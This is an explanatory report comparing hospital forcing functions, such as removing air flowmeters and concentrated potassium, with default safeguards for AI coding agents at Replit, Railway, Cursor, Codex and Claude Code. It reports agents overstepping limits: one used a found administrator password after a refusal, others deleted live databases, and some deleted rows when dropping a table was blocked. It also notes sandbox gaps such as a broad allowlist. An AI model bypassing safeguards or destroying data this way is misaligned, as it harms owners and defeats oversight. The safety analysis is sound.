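Hospitals can usually tell a warning, such as a memo, from an engineering control, such as a locked cabinet, but a single event in an agent's session can act as both. If an agent tries to delete a table and the database refuses, the refusal is an engineering control. The agent also reads the error message, which acts as a warning, and it may then stop, ask for help or look for another way. In the database experiments by Kaya and colleagues, a small model sometimes responded to a refusal by using an administrator's password it had found. The wording of a refusal may therefore matter as well as the refusal itself.

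Measures at different levels can also fail together. Suppose an agent would delete live data in 100 sessions. An instruction stops 60 of these deletions, and an automatic check normally catches 90 percent of the rest. If the two fail independently, 4 deletions get through. But if the 40 deletions that the instruction misses happen because someone labeled the live database "test", a check that relies on the label will miss all 40 too. Adding a higher-ranked measure helps much less when it fails in the same cases as the one below it.

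*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) labels measures by purpose, such as prevention, assurance or recovery, instead of strictly ranking them. It classifies procedural guardrails and limits on an agent's tools both as prevention. Labeling by purpose is closer to the approach that Liberati and colleagues recommend. It makes a missing kind of protection easier to spot, but helps a company less in choosing between two ways of preventing the same accident.

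The assumption that stronger measures are harder to introduce holds for agents only in some cases. The clinic could point its tests at a temporary database by changing one line, which is about as much work as writing a rule. At DataTalks.Club, Grigorev wanted the agent to delete duplicate servers, which it could not have done without the power to delete. Removing that power meant doing the work himself, which he chose to do after the accident.

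## Natural experiments with forcing functions in hospitals

Hospitals have sometimes replaced a rule with a physical change, for example by removing equipment that staff kept misusing. When a whole country does this by a set date, the incident counts before and after form a natural experiment, a comparison that nobody arranged for research. England has two useful cases, air flowmeters and concentrated potassium. The table compares them with wrong-site surgery, which hospitals still try to prevent mainly by checking.

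| April to March | Oxygen patients connected to air | Strong potassium picked by mistake | Wrong-site surgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–19 | 51 | 0 | 233 |
| 2019–20 | 30 | 2 | 226 |
| 2020–21 | 30 | 2 | 150 |
| 2021–22 | 13 | 1 | 179 |
| 2022–23 | 8 | 1 | 178 |
| 2023–24 (provisional) | 3 | 2 | 179 |
| 2024–25 (provisional, to February) | 4 | 0 | 171 |
| 2025–26 (provisional) | 1 | 0 | 166 |

The 2018–19 row uses NHS England's updated count from May 2025, which is higher than the provisional one that HSIB used.

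### Concentrated potassium

Patients who are short of potassium normally get it diluted, through a drip. An undiluted dose injected into a vein can stop the heart. In a parliamentary answer (Hansard, 2004), the health minister Lord Warner confirmed that staff in Britain and elsewhere had mistaken undiluted potassium for saline or water and given it to patients.

In July 2002, England's National Patient Safety Agency told hospitals to remove strong potassium solutions from routine ward stock by 31 October, according to an excerpt published by ISMP Canada, a medication-safety organization. A nurse reaching for saline can't pick up potassium by mistake if the ward doesn't stock it.

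*Evaluation of the implementation of the alert* (Lankshear, Sheldon and Lowson, 2005) reports interviews with staff and an inspection of 207 clinical areas in 20 randomly selected hospital trusts. The trusts had quickly adopted policies that made the concentrate harder to obtain. Only 30 percent of the junior doctors interviewed knew about the alert, compared with 78 percent of nurses. On a ward with no concentrate, even a doctor who had never heard of the alert was protected, which is a large advantage over a rule. Lankshear and colleagues warn that the alert probably succeeded partly because of the kind of change involved, so later alerts might not work as well.

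The zero in 2018–19 looks like proof that the removal worked, but it is weak evidence. If errors happen independently at an average of m a year, the chance of a year with none is:

chance of zero = e^(−m)

The table contains eight potassium errors in eight years, an average of one a year. At that rate, about 37 percent of years, or three in eight, would have no errors by chance, and the table has three such years. Chance could therefore explain the figures for 2018–19 and the year after, even if nothing improved or got worse.

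England had no never events list in 2002, so there is no earlier count on the same definition. The removal may have prevented many deaths, but the size of the effect is unknown. The NHS figures also leave out some cases, including one potassium mix-up among privately funded patients that hospitals reported in 2019 (Clinical Services Journal, *Private hospitals report Never Events for the first time*).

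Hospitals removed potassium concentrate from most places, but some units must keep it because heart bypass surgery requires it. One patient in 2022–23 and another in 2023–24 received potassium instead of fentanyl, a strong painkiller common in operating rooms and intensive care. These errors may have happened in units that still stock the concentrate, but that is only a plausible guess because NHS England doesn't publish where they happened.

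Removing the concentrate also created new problems. *Introducing a change in hospital policy using FMEA methodology* describes a hospital that switched to ready-mixed potassium. Doctors needed a way to get the concentrate in an emergency, so the pharmacy supplied it on prescription for a named patient. The hospital also had to warn staff about giving diabetic patients potassium mixed with glucose.

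The removal also does not prevent dosing mistakes. *Evaluating the Severity of Reported Potassium-Related Errors* found that intensive care staff still made errors with potassium, often by prescribing or giving a solution that was too strong for a small vein. Almost a quarter of the reported errors had consequences for the patient.

### Air flowmeters

Many hospital beds have two gas outlets on the wall, one for oxygen and one for medical air. Each outlet has a flowmeter that controls the flow. The flowmeters look alike, so someone in a hurry can attach a patient's oxygen tube to the air flowmeter. The patient then breathes air while staff believe it is oxygen.

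Early attempts to prevent this relied on people noticing or remembering. NHS Improvement (2019) describes a first national warning, followed by an alert in October 2016. The 2016 alert recommended taking air flowmeters off the wall when not in use, according to the trade journal HSJ's *Alert over hospital air devices after 120 ‘never events’* (2021). Some hospitals also fitted flaps to the air flowmeters as a reminder. In one case HSIB investigated, a patient was on air even though the flap was in place, and a nurse starting a shift found that the patient's blood oxygen had fallen to 76 percent.

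In June 2021 NHS England ordered hospitals to get rid of air flowmeters. *Eliminating the risk of inadvertent connection to medical air via a flowmeter* (2021) explains that hospitals used them mainly to drive nebulizers, which turn liquid medicine into a mist. Portable electric nebulizers could now do this without piped air. Hospitals had until 16 November to buy enough of these, find substitutes for the flowmeters' other uses, discard the flowmeters and cap the outlets they no longer needed. They could keep a flowmeter only for an exceptional use with no alternative, and had to tether it to the equipment it served.

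The alert counted 108 misconnections over the three previous years. The table now gives 111 for the same period, because hospitals add and withdraw reports. In nine cases, staff were trying to resuscitate a patient in cardiac arrest, and six patients died. NHS England could not tell whether oxygen would have saved them.

Misconnections fell from 30 in the year before the order to 8 in the first full year after it, and to 1 in 2025–26. If the average were still 30, the chance of a year with one or none would be about 3 in a trillion, so luck can't explain this fall, as it could the zero count for potassium.

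#### Other explanations for the fall

The 2021 order cannot explain all of the decline, because there were already 21 fewer events in 2019–20 than the year before. By the time of the order, a survey had found that many hospitals no longer used air flowmeters and that others were removing them. This weakens the case that the order was necessary, but it is consistent with the idea that removing the flowmeters prevents these events.

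The fall could also reflect less reporting, especially because staff often don't notice this error. But hospitals report wrong-site surgery through the same system, and those reports rose by 19 percent between 2020–21 and 2022–23 while misconnections fell by 73 percent. The pandemic complicates this comparison because in 2020–21 hospitals did fewer operations and treated unusually many patients with oxygen, so wrong-site surgery would have risen and misconnections would have fallen as normal care resumed. However, a return to normal cannot explain a fall to 1, since there were 51 misconnections in 2018–19, before the pandemic.

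(Comparisons of wrong-site surgery with earlier years are less reliable. NHS England's *Never Events reported as occurring* (2021) lists 40 wrong teeth among the 226 cases in 2019–20, and the breakdowns for later years have no such entry.)

The effect of the physical change is harder to separate from the effect of the pressure to make it. The Care Quality Commission found in 2018 that hospitals often circulated alerts to raise awareness instead of doing what the alerts required. The 2021 order called for a senior executive to coordinate the work, and hospitals that failed to act risked regulatory action. A hospital could also show it had finished, because an inspector can see whether a flowmeter is still on the wall. The same enforcement might have achieved much less if staff had only been asked to take more care.

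#### What the order may have cost

Most new harms from this change would not appear on the never events list. A ward with too few electric nebulizers could delay treatment, so hospitals had to buy enough before discarding the flowmeters. Doctors have to specify the gas because a nebulizer that runs on oxygen may harm patients with lung disease who retain carbon dioxide. No one has published a count of either problem.

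The hazard has not quite disappeared. NHS England recorded two misconnections from April to June 2026, compared with one in the whole previous year. The numbers are small and now include a second reporting system, so the increase doesn't show that the problem is returning.

### Connectors that fit only one line

Syringes for veins and for the spine long had the same fitting, called a Luer connector, so a drug meant for one could be injected into the other. In 2004 the nurse Mayra Cabrera died after an epidural drug, meant for the space around the spinal cord, went into a vein.

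Changing the fittings took about twenty years. Hospital Pharmacy Europe reports that the National Patient Safety Agency issued an alert about epidural injections in March 2007, with a deadline in December. By September 2008, 50 trusts were still working on it and three were assessing whether it applied to them. Safe products were also hard to obtain. Under the agency's plan, trusts that could not find any would list the unsafe products on their risk registers, which records a hazard without removing it.

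A newer fitting, NRFit, does not connect to Luer equipment. According to Clinical Services Journal's *New patient safety alert announced*, NHS organizations had to finish switching to it for spinal and epidural procedures by 31 January 2025.

The never events data can't yet show whether this worked because, as with potassium, the error was already too rare for a year without a case to tell us much. NHS England's *Provisional publication of Never Events* (2024) lists one patient in 2023–24 who received a drug for a spinal block through a vein. There were no cases in 2025–26, the first full year after the deadline, but none were listed in the five years before 2023–24 either.

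People can get around a related design, the oral syringe. Hospitals use it for liquid medicines given by mouth, and it does not fit a drip. But a nurse can draw the medicine into an ordinary syringe, which does fit. In 2025–26, 15 patients received an oral medicine through a vein, compared with 7 in 2018–19. The yearly data don't show how often the use of an ordinary syringe was the cause.

Insulin pens have a similar weakness. They measure the dose, but staff can draw insulin out of them with a syringe and lose that protection. This happened in 5 of the 10 insulin overdoses that NHS England recorded between April 2024 and February 2025. In the other 5, staff used the wrong syringe.

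Physical barriers can also break. Hospitals fit restrictors to stop windows from opening more than a little, but the table records 15 falls over eight years from windows whose restrictor was missing or had failed. The list includes only falls of this kind, so it can't show how many falls working restrictors prevented, but it does show that installing a barrier once is not enough.

### Surgical sponges with bar codes or radio tags

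Surgical sponges are easy to lose in a wound because they soak up blood and look like tissue. Nurses count them before and after an operation. With bar-coded sponges, a nurse scans each one in and out, so the same sponge can't be counted twice. With radio-tagged sponges, staff pass a detector over the patient to find any still inside.

Greenberg and colleagues tested bar codes in a randomized trial of 300 operations, published in the Annals of Surgery in 2008. Scanning revealed 32 discrepancies in the count, compared with 13 in operations with ordinary counting. Counting also took longer with scanning, 5.3 minutes per operation instead of 2.4, and the equipment sometimes caused problems.

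The trial shows that scanning finds more counting errors, but it was far too small to show whether scanning reduces the number of sponges left inside patients. At the median American rate of 1.32 retained items per 10,000 procedures, 300 operations would produce 0.04 cases.

In a much larger before-and-after study, Cima and colleagues reported in 2011 that surgeons at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota left no sponges in patients in 87,404 operations during the 18 months after the clinic introduced coded sponges. The clinic had previously averaged roughly one case every two months, so about nine would have been expected. The drop to zero is very unlikely to be chance. But the study had no comparison hospital, and the clinic had been working on the problem in other ways for years, so the coded sponges may not explain all of the improvement.

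Even a perfect system for tracking sponges would not prevent most cases of retained objects. NHS England's figures for 2025–26 list 121 cases. Tracking surgical and vaginal swabs everywhere could have prevented at most 53 of them (44 percent), plus a few involving packs and pieces of cotton wool if these had tags too. Nearly all the rest involved guide wires, instruments, needles and broken-off parts. Preventing the vaginal swab cases would require tracking in delivery rooms as well as operating theatres.

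Tracking is also only partly a forcing function. Software can leave a count marked as incomplete, but it can't stop a surgeon from closing the wound. If the team skips the scan or assumes the scanner is wrong, the system serves only as a warning.

### A computer block that stopped needed treatment

Warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, can cause dangerous bleeding in patients who also take the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. At the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania, pharmacists phoned doctors who had ordered both drugs, but some doctors kept ordering the two together. *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes a randomized trial of a stronger intervention.

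The trial, first published in 2010, covered 1,971 resident doctors and nurse practitioners at two hospitals. For half of them, the computer blocked orders for the second drug and displayed a message that the combination was "completely prohibited" except in urgent need. For the other half, the pharmacists continued their phone calls.

Doctors could get around the block by calling the pharmacist or by entering that the antibiotic was meant to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia. They used the second route for only seven alerts.

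| | Computer block | Phone call from pharmacist |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts (or orders that would have caused one) | 194 | 148 |
| Not reordered within ten minutes | 111 (57%) | 20 (13.5%) |
| Reordered within ten minutes | 83 (43%) | 128 (86.5%) |

The block cut reordering by about half. Strom and Schinnar describe clinicians as 88 percent less likely to reorder, but this figure comes from an odds ratio of 0.12, which exaggerates the difference when an outcome is this common. The effect was strongest in the first three months, then declined but had not disappeared by the end.

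The ethics board overseeing the trial had been so sure the block would work that it questioned whether denying it to the other group was ethical. The board stopped the trial about a month early because of harm to patients in the group with the block. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, didn't get it as a preventive treatment. Two others had their warfarin delayed, one by a day and one by three days.

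Those four were about 1 in 13 of the 52 patients whose orders triggered the block. None had an infection or clot that the researchers could trace to the delay. Nobody measured how many bleeds the block prevented, so the trial can't show whether the block did more good than harm. It does show that a block can cause a new kind of error while reducing the old one, and that the people who approve it may not expect this.

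Blocking the order was a problem because the order was sometimes right. A patient with a serious infection may need this antibiotic even while taking warfarin. Removing the air flowmeters, by contrast, did not deny anyone the correct treatment as long as nebulizers were available, because no patient who needs oxygen is better off on an air flowmeter.

### Conditions for success

| Measure | Is there one physical route to the error? | Can staff get around it in routine work? | Was a safe alternative ready? | Did the whole country adopt it? |
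|---|---|---|---|---|
| No potassium concentrate on wards | Yes, for picking up the wrong vial | Not where it is gone | Yes, diluted potassium | Yes, by national alert |
| No air flowmeters | Yes | No | Yes, electric nebulizers | Yes, by national order |
| Spinal connectors | Yes, once all the old fittings are gone | Yes, while old fittings remain | Not for years | Yes, but about 20 years late |
| Sponge tracking | No, many objects can be left behind | Yes, by skipping the scan | Not needed | No |
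| Warfarin block | No, doctors can also order by phone | Yes, by phone or by typing a reason | Not always in time | No, two hospitals |

The removal of air flowmeters has the best evidence of success and met all four conditions. But the conditions were present together, so five cases can't show which mattered most or whether all are necessary. The Mayo Clinic, for example, seems to have achieved a good result with sponges without national adoption. National adoption matters most for events that are rare at any one hospital, because a hospital that acts only after its own accident may not act for decades. According to HSJ, the flowmeter misconnections of 2018 to 2021 were spread over 57 organizations, about two each in three years.

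The safe alternative is easy to overlook because it does not itself prevent the error, but without it staff have a good reason to work around the barrier. A nurse with a breathless patient and no electric nebulizer would want to find an old air flowmeter, and might keep one in a drawer for next time.

The first two conditions are especially hard to meet with agents, because agents can try many routes quickly. Blocking one route prevents the harm only if no other route leads to it. The PocketOS agent, for example, happened to use the one route that lacked Railway's delay.

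### Why wrong-site surgery has no single point to block

Wrong-site surgery is further from meeting the first condition than any of these cases. It happens in procedures ranging from nerve blocks to skin operations, with different staff, rooms and instruments, so no single piece of equipment could prevent every error.

Even within one kind of operation, the wrong action is physically the same as the right one. Differently shaped connectors can prevent a drip from being attached to a spinal needle, but a scalpel cuts a left knee as easily as a right one, and only the surgical plan determines which is wrong. A computer could keep the operating record locked until the details on the consent form match those on the schedule, but if someone copied the wrong side onto both, they would match and the operation would go ahead.

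Forcing functions might still help with narrower parts of the problem. Scanning a patient's wristband before the record opens could prevent some procedures on the wrong patient, of which there were 17 in 2025–26. It would not prevent procedures on the wrong side of the body, of which there were 40 that year, because those patients were correctly identified.

An agent that deletes live data instead of test data makes a similar mistake, because it runs the correct command on the wrong target. But an agent running tests doesn't need access to the live database, so that access can be removed. Surgery lacks this option because a surgeon operating on the left knee always has the right knee within reach.

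## What happened when default settings changed

An organization that reads about somebody else's accident still has to recognize the same hazard at home and do something about it. A change to a product's default configuration removes both steps, because the new setting arrives with an update or a new account, even at companies that never heard of the incident behind it. How far it reaches depends on two shares:

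share protected = share of installations that get the new default × share that keep it

Suppose a hosting company makes deletion reversible by default, but only for databases created from now on. If these make up 30 percent of its databases a year later, and owners leave the setting on for 90 percent of them, the change protects 27 percent of all its databases. Nearly all the rest are old databases, and if one were accidentally deleted, outsiders would think the fix had failed.

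### Four changes in ordinary software

Until 2022, anyone who opened an Office document from the internet could click a button to run its macros, which are small programs stored in the document. Criminals used macros to install malware. In February 2022 Microsoft announced that Office would block macros in files from the internet and remove the button. The email-security company Proofpoint found that attackers' use of macro attachments fell by about 66 percent between October 2021 and June 2022. Many customers didn't have the block by then, so attackers were probably reacting to the announcement, and perhaps to an earlier change that switched off an older kind of Excel macro.

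Over the same months, Proofpoint saw attackers' use of disk images, compressed archives and Windows shortcuts rise by nearly 175 percent. Windows marks downloaded files so that Office can recognize them, but at the time a document inside a disk image didn't inherit the mark. Microsoft also paused the change for a few weeks that July after users complained, and older editions of Office got it later.

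Since April 2023, Amazon has blocked public access by default on every new bucket (a container for files in its S3 service), but it left existing buckets unchanged. The monitoring company Datadog found that the share of buckets with such a block rose from 73 percent in 2023 to 79 percent in 2024, while the share open to the public stayed at about 1.5 percent. Some buckets are public on purpose, because they hold a website's images, but a bucket made public by mistake before the change also stays public until somebody finds the error.

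In 2021 Google also began turning on two-step sign-in for existing accounts whose owners had already set up the necessary recovery details. By February 2022 it had enrolled more than 150 million people and reported a 50 percent fall in break-ins among them, though it didn't describe how it made the comparison. It left out people without recovery details, who may have needed the protection most. Attackers adapted here as well. In July 2022 Microsoft described a campaign against more than 10,000 organizations that used fake sign-in pages to pass along the second step and steal the resulting session.

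Google's Android team shifted new code toward memory-safe languages such as Rust, which prevent a common class of bug in which a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't. These bugs made up 76 percent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019, 24 percent in 2024 and less than 20 percent in 2025. The team left most of the old code alone, but programmers kept finding its bugs and added few new ones. Phones that no longer receive updates did not benefit from the change.

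In the macro and sign-in cases, part of the benefit disappeared because attackers looked for another way in. Most harmful agent incidents have no attacker, so a good default might keep more of its benefit in those cases. But an agent can also look for another way to finish its task. For example, agents that could not drop a table deleted its rows instead.

### Replit's separate databases

Replit made the change that most directly addressed its own incident by separating development databases from live ones. It introduced the separation as a test feature in July 2025, the month of the SaaStr deletion, according to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*. By late November 2026, Replit's agent could change only the development database. It can read live data through a read-only copy, according to Replit's *Development and production databases*, and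 the owner has seven days to recover a live database deleted by mistake.

Older applications went much longer without a separate live database by default. In June 2026, owners whose applications used Replit's previous database system still had to switch one on themselves, according to Replit's *Create a Production Database When Publishing*. The November documentation still explains how to recognize an application whose development and live versions share one database, so some customers may have faced the same hazard as SaaStr 16 months after the deletion.

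The protection has limits even for new applications. If the agent deletes a table from the development database, publishing the application can also delete it from the live database, although Replit flags the possible data loss and waits for the owner's approval. The separation also covers only databases that Replit manages, so customers who connect a database from another company have to protect it separately.

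Some customers don't want the separation. In the forum thread *No longer a way to keep PROD and DEV databases in sync*, a user called the separation "honestly a little annoying" during active development and asked for the old arrangement back. Another user suggested giving the live application the development database's address, which would recreate the original hazard. One thread isn't enough to tell how many people do this.

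### Railway's delayed deletion

In August 2025, Railway (2025) introduced the 48-hour delay that the PocketOS agent later bypassed. Deletion had been final until then. The delay applied to volumes deleted through the web dashboard.

On 13 April 2026, a customer lost a volume through the API. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee replied that this route had no such delay. Eleven days later, the PocketOS agent made the same kind of request. Railway extended the delay to the API within about a week (*Changelog #0288*, 2026). It had the remedy and a report of the failure before PocketOS lost its data, but acted only after that widely publicized case.

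The fix may not have worked everywhere at once. On 18 June, a customer accidentally deleted a live project from the command line, and Railway's support staff replied that command-line and API deletions were still immediate and permanent (whoszsubham (2026), *Accidentally deleted production project + Postgres*). The employee may have been using outdated information, or the fix may not have covered deleting whole projects. In August, Railway's support bot told another customer that volumes holding data stay for 48 hours (*Detached volume cannot be deleted* (2026)). That agrees with the changelog, but a customer who depends on the delay would be wise to test it by deleting a scratch volume through the API and trying to restore it.

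Railway also began delaying the deletion of backups. Abdelwahab promised only to revisit how customers choose a token's level of access. Agents that connect through Railway's newer service for AI tools get short-lived access to projects the customer selects, so no permanent token is left on the computer.

### Sandboxes and second models

When Railway announced its fix, Tom's Hardware noted that Cursor and Anthropic had made no similar statement. Both have since changed their default settings. Most coding agents now combine some form of sandbox and classifier. The sandbox lets the agent's commands change only certain files and reach few or no websites. The classifier is a second model that reviews an action before it runs and can block it.

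| Product | On by default | Left to the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Replit | The agent can't change the live database; seven days to recover a removed one | Older applications with a shared database; databases hosted elsewhere |
| Railway | 48-hour delay on deleting volumes, including through the API | Replacing old tokens that have too much access |
| Cursor | Sandbox for most commands, classifier for actions outside it | Stopping the agent from reading files outside the project |
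| OpenAI's Codex | Sandbox without network access; the user approves exceptions | Having a second model review the exceptions |
| Claude Code | Classifier on individual and Team plans; approval prompts on Enterprise plans | Sandbox |

The entries for Replit and Cursor come from documentation dated late November 2026. Those for Codex and Claude Code are older, from June and September, and these products change often. The sources are Cursor's *Run Modes*, OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* and Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*.

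Several of these defaults would have interrupted known accidents. Claude Code's classifier blocks "terraform destroy", the command that deleted the DataTalks.Club platform. It also blocks actions that would irreversibly destroy files that existed before the session. In every mode, an ordinary command to delete the home folder now needs approval from the user or the classifier. A cleanup script that follows Windows junctions would be harder to catch, because it can look harmless to anyone who doesn't know where the junctions lead.

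The PocketOS agent would also meet more obstacles today. Railway's address isn't on Cursor's standard list of permitted websites, so the deletion request would have to leave the sandbox and pass the classifier. But the list includes every address under googleapis.com, which Google uses for managing its cloud services. An agent with a suitable credential could apparently delete a database there from inside the sandbox, without review. The agent could still find such a credential, because Cursor lets it read files outside the project by default. Cursor added a setting in October 2026 that makes the agent ask first, but customers have to turn it on.

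### Did one vendor's fix reach the others?

The large vendors adopted classifiers within a few months. OpenAI released one for Codex in April 2026, Cursor made its own the recommended default on 29 May, and Anthropic did the same for most plans in August. The code editor Zed runs its agent's commands in a sandbox by default. The vendors attribute these changes largely to approval fatigue, in which users stop reading permission requests after seeing too many. Accidents elsewhere may have added pressure, but it is hard to say how much.

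Replit's separation of databases is harder to copy. Replit can enforce it because it both makes the agent and hosts the database, whereas Claude Code works with whatever database the customer connects. A year after the SaaStr incident, Claude Code emptied a live database hosted by Supabase, where Replit's separation did not apply.

Vendors also differed in how they treated existing customers. Gomes and McPeak explain in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that Cursor's new default applied only to new users, and everyone else had to enable it. Cursor encouraged them to do so with a checkbox in its approval prompts. In *Run mode not respected*, a user complained that the box was already checked and that accepting one command had replaced a stricter setting, under which only listed commands ran without approval. A Cursor employee answered in *Cursor Settings > Agents > Run Mode* that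 the new mode is safer for most people on the strict setting, because they click "Run" on every command without thinking. That may be true, but the new setting removed a check for anyone who did read the commands. Anthropic kept the setting of users who had already chosen one and asked them once whether they wanted to change it.

### How people answer approval prompts

Users of Claude Code accept 97 percent of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, also from Anthropic, gives an earlier figure of 93 percent. But users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval.

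Anthropic tested attention to permission prompts more directly in an experiment with 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were hired for a coding study. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers rejected it in 143 cases, or 13.6 percent. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent.

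The classifier let through only six of the commands that testers rejected, so using both checks would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic was also arguing for a product change. Still, the gap of 800 commands between the classifier and the testers is too large to dismiss.

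The classifier does worse on real mistakes. In an earlier test, it missed 17 percent of 52 dangerous actions that Claude had attempted in real sessions. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had approved. For example, it could treat a request to clean up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic concedes that switching to the classifier is arguably a step backward for someone who checks every action carefully.

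Many people avoid the permission prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips nearly all permission checks, and 62 percent of users have either used that mode or told the program not to ask again about shell commands. As of June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules covered any command run through Python or a similar program, which in practice lets the agent do almost anything.

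People also loosen control as they gain experience. In another Anthropic study, new users let about 20 percent of sessions run with full automatic approval, according to The Decoder. The share exceeds 40 percent among people with around 750 sessions, according to the security newsletter Resilient Cyber. Experienced users may have learned which tasks are safe, or they may just not have had an accident yet.

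OpenAI found similar habits among its own staff. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority allowed every command that begins with "python". One settings file always allowed Codex to start another copy of itself with no sandbox and no approvals.

### Three developers with approvals off

*The Vulnerability With No CVE* (Salomon, Shaked and Noga, 2026) describes a case from a security company in which three developers on one team had turned off their agents' approval prompts for individual commands because the prompts interrupted their work. The developers' computers also held credentials for the company's live databases. While helping with ordinary debugging, two of the agents deleted tables from live systems.

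Both were temporary tables that the developers had recently created and meant to rebuild. The company lost no data, and its review found that the deletions were authorized, so it recorded no incident. But nothing in the setup would have distinguished a temporary table from an important one before the agent deleted it.

This is an anecdote. The underlying records are confidential, the writers work for a security company, and they state that the case is not an estimate of how common such setups are. It is still useful for thinking about recurrence, because a count of incidents would have missed the team until an agent chose the wrong table.

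Salomon and colleagues propose recording the setup as a vulnerability, even if nothing has gone wrong. The record would name the affected computers and credentials, the person responsible and the change required. It would stay open until someone had confirmed by testing that the agents could no longer delete live tables without a separate check, or until a named person had accepted the risk for a limited time. For this team, they suggest read-only access to live databases by default, with broader access granted briefly when a task needs it.

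### The cost of strict defaults

The main objection to strict defaults is that they slow people down and lead them to choose looser settings. OpenAI's experience supports this. Before it released its automatic reviewer, Codex users could choose between frequent approval requests and a mode with no enforced limits, and Trębacz and colleagues report that the requests pushed people toward the mode without limits. Anthropic reports that business customers who adopted its classifier submit about 25 percent more code changes, though teams that adopt new features early may have been more productive already. These reports show people loosening the settings of a product they already use, but it is less clear whether strict defaults also drive them to a competitor.

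Safer defaults don't have to mean more approval prompts, however. Cursor found that sandboxed agents stopped 40 percent less often than unsandboxed ones. In OpenAI's illustration of its internal use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720 would have needed a person's approval under the old system. Instead, an automatic reviewer approved 713 and rejected 7. The agent found a safer method after 4 of the rejections, so only 3 actions reached a person. The reviewer doesn't check what happens inside the sandbox, which is a weakness if the sandbox contains something valuable.

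Narrow credentials and delayed deletion interrupt people even less. A read-only credential interrupts people only when a task needs to change live data. Railway's delay doesn't interrupt anyone at the moment of deletion, and it works even if nobody was watching the agent.

These defaults do have drawbacks. A customer who contacted Railway in August wanted a volume deleted but could not shorten the 48-hour delay. A delay also helps only if someone notices the loss in time, and it may not cover every kind of loss. Replit users can restore a whole deleted database within seven days, but restoring deleted rows requires a different tool. Sandboxes need maintenance because, as Anthropic points out, someone has to configure each new ability the agent needs.

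Cutting the number of prompts might also make people read the remaining ones more carefully, but Anthropic's experiment suggests that this would not be enough. Testers rejected only about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session, and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.
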